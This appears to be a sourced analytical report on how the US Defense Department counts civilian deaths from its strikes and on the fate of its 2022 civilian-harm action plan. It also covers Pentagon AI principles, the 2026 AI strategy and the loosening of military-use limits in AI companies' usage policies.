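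This was the kind of mistake the two dissenters had described. The people who ordered the strike believed they had hit militants, so their own records supported the wrong answer. Journalists could reach the scene because it was in a capital city that the world's press was watching. A similar mistake in a remote village might never have come to light. The case shows that a confident first assessment is weak evidence about who died, though a single case can't show how often such mistakes happen.

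### The 153 deaths reported for 2025

The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, compared with two killed and two injured in 2024, according to *US military operations killed 153 civilians* (Singh and Ali, 2026). All the deaths it counted for 2025 were from three air strikes in April, during a campaign against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen and was attacking ships in the Red Sea.

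The department counts five dead in Sanaa, 80 at the Ras Isa fuel port and 68 near Saada, where a strike hit a detention centre for migrants. The Saada figure is uncertain because of an apparent error in the report. A table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the accompanying text reverses the two numbers. The total is 153 using the table's figure and 132 using the text's.

Outside counts of the whole campaign are higher than the official figure, though much closer to it than in earlier wars. Responsible Statecraft's *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year* (2026) cites a count of at least 238 deaths by the Yemen Data Project, a monitoring group. Airwars tracked reports of at least 224. In Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), the Yemeni organisation Mwatana for Human Rights counted 208 deaths and 341 injuries.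 Its staff visited several strike sites and conducted 59 interviews for a study that also covered earlier US strikes.

| Campaign | Official deaths | Outside count | Official figure as a share of the outside count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raqqa | 162 | More than 1,600 (Airwars and Amnesty) | About 10% |
| Iraq and Syria, 2017 | 793, after revision | 3,923 to 6,102 (Airwars) | 13% to 20% |
| Yemen, March to May 2025 | 153 | 208 (Mwatana), 224 (Airwars), 238 (Yemen Data Project) | 64% to 74% |

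The last row does not prove that the Pentagon has become better at counting. Two very deadly strikes account for almost all its total, and the Houthis' television channel broadcast footage of the dead at Ras Isa. The counts for that strike nearly agree. The Yemen Data Project recorded at least 80 deaths, according to *Trump’s Bombing Campaign in Yemen Killed 95 Civilians in One Week* (2025), and Airwars recorded at least 84, according to Middle East Eye's *Unprecedented civilian death toll*. But the Pentagon's assessors also used open-source reporting, so the agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

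The remaining gap of 55 to 85 deaths probably comes mostly from smaller incidents. On 1 February 2026, about nine months after the campaign ended, Central Command was still assessing reports of 15 such incidents, all from non-governmental organisations. Accepting those reports could close much of the gap. The department also relied on outsiders in Africa, where all six reports that its command acted on in 2025 came from civil society groups or open sources.

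Because the area was contested, the Pentagon's assessors did not visit the three Yemeni sites or interview witnesses. That is a good reason not to send American soldiers, but Amnesty International (2025) was still able to interview 15 survivors of the strike on the detention centre. It concluded that the attack was indiscriminate and called for a war crimes investigation. The department maintains that it has a strong record of complying with the law of war.

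The department also decided not to offer condolence payments for any of the three strikes. Finley (2026) noted in *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* that it gave no reason. By contrast, it said after the Kabul strike that it was committed to offering payments.

The largest omission from the 2025 total stems from how the Pentagon defines a civilian. That year US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that they said belonged to "narco-terrorists". The department assessed that the strikes caused no civilian casualties, and referred readers to its manual on who counts as a civilian under the law of war. Annie Shiel of the Center for Civilians in Conflict replied that the strikes killed more than 100 people in 2025 by the government's own count, and that these people were civilians accused of a crime outside any armed conflict. Counting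 them would raise the year's total above 250. By August 2026 the boat strikes had killed at least 221 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026). The disagreement is about the victims' legal status, so better video or more site visits would not settle it.

The total for 2025 may still change, since the department can reopen old cases. In the same report, it added eight deaths from a January 2018 ground operation in Iraq, after an assessment that included witness interviews and site visits. It also added a teenage boy to the victims of an April 2018 air strike in Somalia, where it had previously acknowledged only a woman and a child. Civil society groups had supplied new information, and staff re-examined the video using new methods. The department deserves credit for these corrections, but they came more than seven years after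 the operations.

### Why the military doubts outside counts

The department gives several reasons why its figures differ from outside counts. Some organisations rely heavily on media reports, which can be incomplete or wrong. The military also has flight plans, video and intelligence that nobody else can see. And an enemy may spread false claims, so staff must assess each source's reliability. This last concern is reasonable in places like Yemen, where much of the early information came from authorities at war with the United States.

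By March 2019, Airwars had logged 2,790 alleged events in Iraq and Syria, with as many as 28,000 deaths. That total is the maximum alleged, so it would be wrong to compare it with the coalition's confirmed deaths as though it were Airwars' own estimate. The coalition had acknowledged 1,190 deaths by the beginning of 2019 and raised this to at least 1,377 by April 2020, according to its own *Monthly Civilian Casualty Report* (CJTF-OIR, 2020).

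Airwars replies that the military often dismissed allegations only to concede them months later. It thinks officers treated outside reports as attacks on their reputation instead of learning from them. The number of conceded events for 2017 rose from 93 to 157, which supports the first claim. RAND's verdict on the two sets of procedures is stronger support, because RAND worked at Congress's request and had access to officials.

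The Yemen figures allow a rough test of whether distant monitors exaggerate. Mwatana, which sent people to some of the sites, counted 7% fewer deaths than Airwars and 13% fewer than the Yemen Data Project. The other two may have slightly overcounted, or Mwatana may have missed some incidents. The Pentagon's figure is 26% below Mwatana's, so exaggeration by distant monitors cannot explain most of the gap between the Pentagon's count and theirs in this campaign. It might explain more of the gap in a battle like Raqqa, where several forces were firing into the same city and it was harder to tell whose weapon had killed someone.

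### Civilian deaths in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Estimates of the dead, most of them children, range from more than 150 to the 175 given by Iranian officials. President Trump said Iran had hit the school. But American responsibility is fairly well established. The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) describes the preliminary findings of a US military investigation, which were that the United States had carried out the attack.

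Figures for the whole war are less certain. Responsible Statecraft cites an estimate by HRANA, a US-based monitoring group, of at least 1,700 civilian deaths. Amnesty's Iran researcher cited official figures of at least 2,362. Neither figure separates American strikes from Israeli ones, so neither shows how many civilians the United States killed.

In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators that the school was the only civilian casualty incident he knew of after more than 13,600 US strikes. Airwars had recorded more than 300 incidents in Iran, though Israeli strikes may have caused some of them. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked about reports of damage to 22 schools and several hospitals, Cooper replied that there was "no way we can corroborate that".

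One incident in 13,600 strikes would be far below the rate in the military's own past figures. Up to April 2017, the coalition against Islamic State had accepted 118 reports of civilian casualties from 21,035 strikes. At that rate, US forces in Iran would have caused about 76 such incidents. The coalition also counted individual engagements, and a strike could include several. The rate per engagement gives about 36 incidents. The targets and weapons in Iran were different, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, the most likely explanation for Cooper's answer is that his command had not yet looked into most of the reports. He also told lawmakers that nine of the ten people working on reducing civilian harm at his command had moved to other posts over the past year.

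Cooper promised an unclassified report on the school strike, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), and said in May that the investigation was nearly over. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that lawmakers publicly called for the findings in July. In mid-August Reed said the department had still not submitted them. In September the Iranian state broadcaster cited officials involved in the inquiry as saying that Washington had known within hours that its forces were responsible (Press TV, *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab*, 2026). Iran has an obvious interest in that claim, which others could check if the investigation were published.

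## The Pentagon's 2022 civilian-harm action plan and its inspector general's audit

In January 2022, five months after the drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm from US operations. The Pentagon published it that August as the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. Unlike most harm-reduction commitments, it consisted of specific tasks with dates. Several outside bodies tried to check whether the department had carried out these tasks, but they sometimes reached different conclusions about the same one.

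### What the plan promised

Hunke, Shiel and Voss (2024) list the plan's 11 objectives in *Tracking Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP)*, a study for the non-profits Center for Civilians in Conflict and the Stimson Center. The Pentagon would create a steering committee of senior officials to run the programme and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise and train the commands. It would improve guidance and training, learn more about the civilians living around a target, and take steps to stop troops mistaking civilians for fighters. It also promised to standardise its records of civilian harm, its assessments of reports and its responses to victims. Two objectives dealt with allies and partner forces, and the last was to create dedicated posts.

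The 133 actions under these objectives fell into four phases matching US fiscal years, which end on 30 September. According to the DoD Inspector General (2026), 26 actions were assigned to fiscal 2022, 73 to 2023, 24 to 2024 and 10 to 2025. The Pentagon published the plan on 25 August 2022, so the first phase lasted only five weeks. Hunke and colleagues understood the plan to require only that work on each action begin in its assigned year and that all actions be finished by 30 September 2025. The inspector general's evaluators were stricter and counted work that overran its timeline as delayed.

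The department received $41.75 million for the plan in fiscal 2023, according to GAO's *Civilian Harm* (2024). About two-thirds of this was for staff in existing offices. The plan called for 166 new posts in all. Another $5 million went to a school for "red teams", which challenge planners' assumptions, including that a target is an enemy.

The Army opened the Center of Excellence in March 2023. Its director, Michael McNerney, co-wrote RAND's 2022 study of how the department handles civilian casualties. By August 2023 the Center had only seven of the 30 staff it planned to have by the end of September, and it never reached the 70 that the Army wanted by fiscal 2025. Across the department, however, offices had filled nearly all of the 166 posts by November 2024.

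### The laws behind the plan

Two federal laws require parts of this programme, though not the action plan itself. A 2018 law, now a note to section 134 of title 10 of the US Code, requires a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. The policy must cover, among other things, a way for the public to report casualties and the sharing of lessons. Section 184 of title 10, which Congress passed a few months after the plan came out, requires the secretary to operate the Center of Excellence and gives the center specific duties.

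The Pentagon issued the policy as Instruction 3000.17 in December 2023, 16 months after the plan. Hunke and colleagues found that the wait delayed work on many objectives, partly because offices needed the instruction's official definition of "civilian harm" before they could update manuals and courses. The definition covers casualties and damage to civilian objects. It also includes wider effects, such as the loss of essential services, but the military considers these only "to the extent practicable". Hunke and colleagues objected that such effects are still harm even when a military cannot practicably do anything about them.

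The instruction required the department to carry out the policy through the phases of the action plan. A secretary who abandons the plan may therefore leave a legally required policy without the staff and tools it needs.

### GAO and the missing measure of improvement

In March 2024, GAO published a review of the early work on the plan. It first checked whether the plan drew on what the military had already learned. Policy officials had named nine earlier studies as fundamental, and GAO found 61 of the studies' 68 recommendations in the plan. This count was generous because GAO included a recommendation if any part of it appeared. GAO was also checking only the plan's text here, not whether anyone was carrying it out.

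Five of the seven missing recommendations concerned particular operations or parts of the department, and one was for more public messaging about enemies' unlawful tactics. The most important omission was a proposal by both RAND and the Joint Staff team to use a range of casualty estimates instead of a single number. A Joint Staff official told GAO that a single confirmed figure was more accurate and that the department did not want to be held accountable to an inaccurate range.

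GAO also asked officials how they would know whether the plan was working, and those from six parts of the department could not say. Central Command officials did not know what the plan's "end state" was. Special Operations Command officials said there was currently no deficiency to correct. A Navy official said junior staff were asking what the plan was supposed to fix. The policy office tracked when actions started but had not discussed any other measure of performance.

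GAO therefore recommended goals and measures for the plan's effect, and the Pentagon refused to set them. It argued that progress on the plan's actions was already an appropriate measure. It also said it could not base goals on civilian harm in current operations because there had been few recent cases. GAO replied that it was not asking for a casualty target and that a period with few cases was a good time to choose measures. The Pentagon also complained that some officials GAO quoted did not speak for their commands. GAO pointed out that the Pentagon itself had identified them as experts on the plan.

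The Pentagon was right that a handful of incidents a year is too few to show a trend, but without another measure it could not tell which of the 133 actions were useful. GAO's example, the share of commanders who had received training, would not have helped much, since it also measures activity rather than results. More useful measures might have been how often a red team's objection changed a strike, or how long a command took to assess a report of civilian deaths. The lack of such measures mattered more in 2025, when the programme's defenders had to justify it to a sceptical new secretary.

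### How the inspector general rated progress

The inspector general's evaluators worked from October 2024 to September 2025 and published their report in May 2026. They set out to rate all 133 actions using offices' written answers, supporting documents, public sources and summaries of the steering committee's meetings. Policy officials refused them access to a committee meeting and to the tracking tool, and never supplied the committee's governing documents, which they had requested. The officials said the tool would not help because offices had entered their progress incorrectly. If so, the committee overseeing the plan also lacked reliable information about the plan's progress.

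The evaluators gave each office one of five ratings for each action it was responsible for:

- Complete: the office had finished, and the work met the intent of the action.
- Waived: the steering committee had excused the office.
- On track: the work met the intent and should finish within the plan's timeline.
- On track but delayed: the office had missed the timeline but should finish by the end of September 2025.
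- At risk: evidence was lacking, the work might not meet the intent, or the office had no plan to finish by then.

They then combined these ratings, first into a rating for each action and then into one for each objective.

| Combined rating | Rule for an action | Rule for an objective |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every assigned office has finished | Every action is complete |
| Mostly complete | Over 50% of offices, but not all, have finished or are on track (including delayed) | Over 50% of actions, but not all, are complete or mostly complete |
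| Partially complete | 10% to 50% of offices have finished or are on track (including delayed) | 10% to 50% of actions are complete or mostly complete |
| At risk | Under 10% of offices have finished or are on track, or the work may not meet the intent | Under 10% of actions are complete or mostly complete, or the objective would not achieve its intent |

Because work on track counts the same as finished work, an objective can be rated "mostly complete" before anyone has finished anything. Suppose an objective has ten actions and each applies to ten commands, for 100 tasks in total. On six of the actions, six commands are on track and four are at risk. On the other four actions, every command is at risk. Each of the first six actions is rated mostly complete because 60% of its commands are on track, and the objective is rated mostly complete because 60% of its actions are. Yet only 36 of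 the 100 tasks are on track, and none are finished.

In a similar case, the evaluators rated the objective on records mostly complete as of February 2025, even though users had found its database unusable. The Army was building the database to hold reports of civilian harm from every command and had completed three of five planned test releases.

The audit also gives two different overall results for that month. Its main text counts seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partially complete, while an appendix counts six and five. The main text does not name its seven, so readers cannot tell which objective was rated differently. The appendix is probably more reliable because it names each objective and explains its rating.

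### What the audit found

By February 2025 the department had done much of what it promised. It had issued the policy and set up the Center, the Joint Staff had updated eight of its manuals, and five of the ten commands had drafted their own policies on civilian harm. The department had made less progress in preparing for operations. Only three commands showed that they had even partly covered the civilian environment in their operational or contingency plans, and only a few had practised using their cells for assessing reports of harm.

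The plan was running late before the new administration changed course. In February 2025 the evaluators thought 10 actions would probably miss the final deadline. Offices had struggled to hire qualified people through the slow civilian hiring system, and some had to wait for other offices to finish their work. The policy office, for example, took until October 2024 to finish its framework for judging how well allies protect civilians, so the commands could not assess all their allies in time.

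The evaluators also blamed the steering committee. It did not name the responsible offices until the plan's final year, and it relied on those offices to report their own progress in a tool whose data a policy official called incomplete and inaccurate. Hunke and colleagues had heard similar criticism in 2024 from people familiar with the committee's meetings, who described a "checking the box mentality".

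Two actions show how an office can produce the required document without solving the problem. Action 5.e told the Joint Staff to standardise the terms that its operations and intelligence manuals use for levels of certainty. The Joint Staff copied the terms from its intelligence manual into other manuals. The evaluators thought this might not meet the intent, because the manuals are only advisory and still do not say how certain a commander must be that a target is an enemy before attacking. The Joint Staff replied that the action required only standard terms in manuals. It has the better argument on the wording, but the objective was to prevent mistaken attacks, and two commanders who use the same terms can still require different amounts of evidence.

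Action 7.f called for minimum standards for the cells that assess civilian harm, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult. The Joint Staff published an instruction on civilian harm, but the evaluators found that it lacked these standards. This is more serious than the failure on 5.e, because the standards were the purpose of the action. They could also have reduced the variation between commands that the Joint Staff's review had criticised in 2018.

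An outsider would have had trouble spotting either problem. The Pentagon denied Hunke and colleagues access to its updated manuals, so they marked an update as complete once they could confirm that it existed. They disclosed this rule, which was reasonable for people without access, but it gives full credit even to a document with nothing useful in it. They also disclosed that Loren Voss had helped to draft the plan while working at the Pentagon, which is another limitation of their study.

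In July 2025 the evaluators changed all 11 objectives to "at risk" because one or more of the responsible offices had stopped work. They concluded that the department had fully implemented none of the objectives by the September deadline. This test is much stricter than the percentages, which would still have made an action mostly complete if one of ten commands had stopped and the other nine had carried on. The evaluators could rely on the rule about intent, but the losses of staff and money are better evidence of the decline than the new ratings, which do not show how far each objective had fallen.

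The objective on the steering committee had only four actions, yet three bodies judged it differently. Hunke and colleagues found that the department had started and kept up all the required work. The Joint Staff said the objective was complete by December 2024, citing the committee's conclusion. The evaluators initially rated it partially complete, noting that they had not received the committee's rules and that offices had given the committee inaccurate data. They then changed the rating to "at risk" because the committee had stopped meeting. It had met seven times, but the plan called for it to oversee the work until the end, and it did not meet in the nine months after December 2024.

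### The reversal in 2025

Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in January 2025 and promised to focus on "lethality". In February the acting head of the policy office and the secretary of the Army each sent him proposals to abolish the Center or cut it heavily. The Army also wanted to cancel the action plan and the instruction. It considered the programme redundant, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Some officers had similarly told GAO in 2023 that the military already did everything it could to protect civilians.

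Hegseth also asked the military's top commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the programme's staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and ending the programme. A memo that reporters reviewed shows that nine commanders chose the 65% cut. This was the mildest option, so their votes do not show that they wanted a large cut. The other two, responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations, rejected all three options and asked to keep the full programme. Central Command argued in a separate memo for keeping all 16 of its programme staff and warned that cuts would increase the risk of hitting the wrong target. Commanders have an interest in keeping their staff, but they would also have gained most from dropping the programme if it had got in the way of fighting.

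Hegseth never announced a decision, but offices began to act as though he had. One command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. An official at another command told the evaluators that the command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. The Army stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center, and in June it cut the programme's funding and posts in its budget estimates for fiscal 2026.

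By the start of the Iran war in February 2026, the programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had one person, though it had said it needed at least nine. The programme had cost about $80 million a year.

The Center survived with nine staff. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes the Center's unreleased annual report for fiscal 2025. The Center had trained 212 people before the cuts and had expected to be fully operational by the end of 2025. It still contributed to a classified study of the 2025 campaign in Yemen, but a defense official said it was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the strikes themselves. According to the annual report, dated April 2026, the department will make the report public. In July, Hegseth's office said only that it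 expected to release the report that summer.

The Joint Staff and the commands warned the evaluators that the cuts would increase the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. It is harder to say whether the cuts have already led to deaths. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) cites sources who told CNN that short-staffed civilian-harm teams had probably contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. Current and former staff of the programme were more cautious, telling ProPublica that a stronger team could have made a difference in Yemen or Iran but that it was impossible to know whether it would have prevented deaths. There is no agreed measure of the programme's effect, so there is little to compare the deaths with.

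### The dispute over the law

The evaluators concluded that the department "may not comply" with Instruction 3000.17 because it lacked many of the people and tools needed to carry out the instruction. They also found that the Center lacked tools it needed for its legal duties, including the database, which was supposed to support three of its nine statutory purposes. They recommended that the policy office draw up a plan to comply with both laws.

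Elbridge Colby, who now heads that office, replied in December 2025 that no such plan was needed. He argued that the department had met the 2018 law by naming a senior official, and that it complied with section 184 because the Center still had full-time staff. He added that the policy and the Center should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The DoD Inspector General answered that the official must also develop the policy and oversee compliance with it, and that section 184 lists tasks the Center must perform.

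Colby's interpretation is hard to accept because it would let the department satisfy both laws with one appointment and a few employees. But the evaluators did not prove a violation either. They cited no minimum staffing level in either law, and a missing tool does not prove that the Center neglected a duty. *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, a Center for Civilians in Conflict analysis that Just Security published, goes further than the audit by treating the violation as established.

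How commands have handled reports of harm provides more direct evidence. The Intercept reported that when the monitoring group Airwars tried to report civilian casualties from the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, it learned that Southern Command had no mechanism for receiving such reports. The Pentagon told Airwars to send its reports to the Center, so the public still had a way to report casualties, but the Center had only nine staff.

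At his Senate hearing in May, Admiral Brad Cooper also acknowledged that Central Command had not looked into the reports of strikes on Iranian schools and hospitals, although the department's policy required it to, according to Just Security. Five days later, Cooper told a House committee that his team had spent the weekend on the reports and had matched only the Minab school to a US strike. The policy describes a standing system for such reviews, but this one began only after senators asked about the reports.

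The Joint Staff accepted some of the audit's recommendations in part but disputed many of its findings. It asked the evaluators to delete their criticism of the steering committee and to say that the department was still meeting its legal requirements. The evaluators clarified some points but kept their conclusions, noting that the Joint Staff had offered no new evidence. The Joint Staff did not dispute the warning that cuts would raise the risk of civilian casualties, but it asked the evaluators to attribute the warning to the Joint Staff alone instead of to the commands, because most of the text came from its own earlier comments. When the report was published, the evaluators still classed both recommendations as unresolved.

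### Was the audit too mild?

Wes Bryant, who led the Center's work on assessing civilian harm, told The Intercept that the audit was "completely whitewashed of the truth". He said it ignored a deliberate attempt to shut the programme down immediately, which eliminated 90% of posts, and that the Center now existed only on paper. The department forced Bryant out after he spoke publicly against the cuts, so he has reason to be angry with it. But other sources also put the loss of staff at about 90%.

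Bryant is right that the evaluators softened their account of the attempt to abolish the Center, although they did report the proposals to abolish it, the end of funding and the departure of staff. They wrote of "many" lost or reassigned personnel without giving a department-wide number, and they left out the commanders' poll. They also gave slow hiring and poor guidance as the main causes of delay and treated the cuts as a further problem. That order makes sense for the period up to February 2025, but after that it understates the importance of the decision to withdraw money and people.

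Their recommendations were also modest. They asked the Joint Staff to supply sample guidance and the policy office to write a compliance plan, but they did not ask Hegseth to restore the posts or make a decision. But the plan would have had to specify the staff and tools the law required, and Colby declined to write one.

### The response in Congress and a possible revival

On the day the audit came out, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." In July ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth with detailed questions about staff, money and compliance, and asked why the department had refused the inspector general access (Crow and Warren, 2026). Before the Senate confirmed them, Hegseth and Colby had promised to cooperate with the inspector general. The Pentagon told ProPublica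 that it would respond directly to the lawmakers.

Congress has more power over the programme through the programme's budget. It provided $11.6 million for fiscal 2026 even though the Pentagon had asked for cuts, according to information obtained by the Center for Civilians in Conflict. That is less than a sixth of the $72.8 million the department once estimated it would need. The money is vaguely labelled "conflict operations analysis", and the lawmakers asked whether the department had spent any of it on protecting civilians. The Pentagon appears to have requested no dedicated funding for fiscal 2027.

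The department may still restore part of the programme. Colby had told the inspector general that the department needed no plan for complying with the law. Four months later, in April 2026, he sent Hegseth a proposal for 70 full-time staff, according to Defense One. The regional commands would rebuild their teams, and the Center would move from the Army, which no longer wanted it, to the Joint Staff. Colby wrote that this would be enough for investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims.

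Seventy people would be about three times the number left at the start of the Iran war. It would also be 35% of the original staff, the same share the department would have kept under the option that most of its commanders (nine) chose in 2025. The department would have spent more than a year losing experienced people before returning to that option.

In late August 2026 this was still only a proposal. Thompson and colleagues pointed out that month that the instruction and both laws remained in force. In September an international group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters. The United States had co-founded the group but sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

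## The Pentagon's AI principles and AI companies' limits on military use

The Pentagon has also made promises about how it will use AI, and the companies that sell it AI have made their own in usage policies that restrict what customers may do with a model. In early 2026, the Pentagon told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to accept any lawful use of its technology. Anthropic refused to give up two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The lawsuits that followed showed outsiders how such limits work inside a military network.

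### Four promises about military AI

In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI:

- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgement and remain answerable for how they use the system.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
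- Governable: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

An outsider could check reliability against test reports and could check governability by watching an operator shut a system down. It is harder to say what would count as "appropriate" judgement or "deliberate" steps. The principles also set no deadlines and do not require the department to publish anything.

The Defense Department's June 2022 plan for implementing the principles listed 64 lines of effort and named offices to lead them. Some results are public, such as a toolkit the department released in November 2023 to help project teams apply the principles. The release shows that one office did its job, but checking whether project teams use the toolkit would require the department's own records.

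Official reviews from these years found gaps in the department's preparations. The inspector general reported in June 2020 that the department had not finished its framework for governing AI, and that offices and contractors did not consistently protect the data in their AI projects. GAO found in 2023 that the department lacked department-wide guidance for buying AI and had not defined who belonged to its AI workforce. Without that definition, the department could not show that it had trained its AI staff. These reviews covered guidance, staffing and data security, so they do not show whether any system in the field met the principles.

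The department issued its directive on autonomy in weapons, number 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

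The senior reviews are the easiest part of these promises to check, because a review either took place before the decision or did not. But the department does not routinely publish the results. Congress has required the department to report to it any changes to the directive and the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, so the public depends mostly on what members of Congress choose to disclose.

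The fourth promise is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed. It repeats much of the 2020 principles, is not legally binding and provides for no inspectors. Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's policy chief, said the declaration would advance international norms and create a community for exchanging best practices, according to an official account carried by the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. Outsiders can check which states have endorsed it and whether they meet, but can learn little from either about how a military uses AI.

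Few people have tried to measure outcomes. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early US experiments with AI in targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which rose when the military introduced the technology. AI may not have caused the rise, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and carried out many more of them. But the findings undercut any claim that AI had made those strikes safer for civilians.

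### What the 2026 strategy changed

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a new AI strategy in a memo to the department's senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (An aligned system does what people intend.) He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. He also told officials to remove "blockers" in areas that included testing and certification, and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

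The strategy measures success by how fast the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. None of these measures explicitly counts errors, accidents or harm to civilians. A project could therefore do well on speed and use while making serious mistakes, which would count against it only if officials included them under mission impact.

Hegseth also gave "responsible AI" a different meaning. Under that heading he banned models with ideological "tuning" and models whose usage policies might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The passage on responsible AI leaves out human judgement, reliability and the ability to switch a system off, which had been central to the 2020 principles. Defense One described responsible AI and ethical considerations as among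 the blockers that the strategy would eliminate, which goes slightly beyond the text, since the strategy does not list them as blockers.

The strategy does not revoke any of the four earlier promises by name, so they appear to remain formally in force. However, Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo. The principles and the directive are also policy, not statute, so the new board may be able to waive parts of them. The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers, so an outsider could find the directive unchanged on the department's website without knowing which weapons the department had exempted from it.

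The department had already cut the staff who oversee weapons testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to about 45. The office independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and it had begun to deal with AI. The Army, Navy and Air Force still run their own tests, but each has an interest in seeing its own weapons pass.

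Some senators want to put limits into law. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) described Senate steps to regulate how the department develops and uses AI, but found that important gaps in civilian protection remained. In November, nearly seven years after the department adopted its principles, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed that lawmakers ask defence officials questions that are still very basic, such as how they use AI in targeting and what protections they have against civilian harm.

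### The AI assistant for civilian-harm staff

While the department was cutting its civilian-protection staff, its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was developing an AI assistant. The Center's annual report, which is now public, describes a narrower tool than software that decides whether a strike killed civilians. The Intercept's report that the assistant would "accelerate assessments" might suggest that broader role.

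The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes the assistant as a prototype that helps staff analyse data about the civilian environment during operations. The Center built it by adding its knowledge base on civilian harm to AskSage, the Army's AI platform. The Center then worked with a company to try the assistant inside the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software that commands use to follow operations and plan attacks.

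During an exercise, civil affairs staff in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the assistant to check information about the civilian environment in 97% less time. Representatives of three other corps then asked for enhanced versions, partly to improve targeting decisions.

The Center did not publish an error rate or say who, if anyone, checked the assistant's answers. The time saved is not evidence that the assistant protects civilians, since staff could be approving wrong information faster. A better test would give the assistant and experienced analysts the same locations, some wrongly labelled, and compare how many errors each missed. The results would be especially important because the cuts left the Center with few people to notice mistakes.

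The Center's report does not mention any command using the assistant to decide whether a report of civilian deaths is credible, though commands may do so later. A study on assessing civilian harm in large wars, which the Center commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommended using AI to analyse the data.

### How four companies loosened their policies

Company usage policies are easier to track than the Pentagon's promises because the companies publish them with dates. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic all relaxed their limits on military use between 2024 and 2026.

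| Company | Earlier public rule | Change | What the change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | January 2024: removes "military and warfare" but keeps a ban on developing or using weapons | Military work that does not involve weapons |
| Anthropic | No weapons or surveillance uses, with no exception for governments | June 2024: allows exceptions for selected government agencies | Foreign intelligence analysis, but not weapons, domestic surveillance or malicious cyber operations |
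| Meta | No military, warfare or espionage uses of its Llama models | November 2024: exempts US national security agencies and their contractors | Military and intelligence uses by those agencies and contractors |
| Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025: removes both pledges | Any use that Google judges acceptable under broader principles, including respect for international law |

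Google did the most to weaken outside scrutiny when it dropped its 2018 pledge, which ruled out technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". An outsider could compare a contract with those words, but it is much harder to prove that Google has badly weighed benefits and risks, as its new policy requires. In December 2025, ten months after the change, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff that uses Google's Gemini. Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that staff could use it for tasks such as research and writing documents. The old pledge would probably have allowed those tasks too, so the launch does not show what Google gained by dropping it.

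Meta's limit was also weak, because anyone can download its Llama models and run them privately, so Meta usually cannot see how people use them. Days before Meta announced its exemption for US agencies, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on Llama despite the ban on military use.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an Anthropic policy for the Pentagon's platform partners that was separate from the company's public policy. By January 2026 this separate policy permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were far fewer than those Anthropic announced in 2024, so an auditor who read only the public policy would have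 thought the military was under stricter rules than it was.

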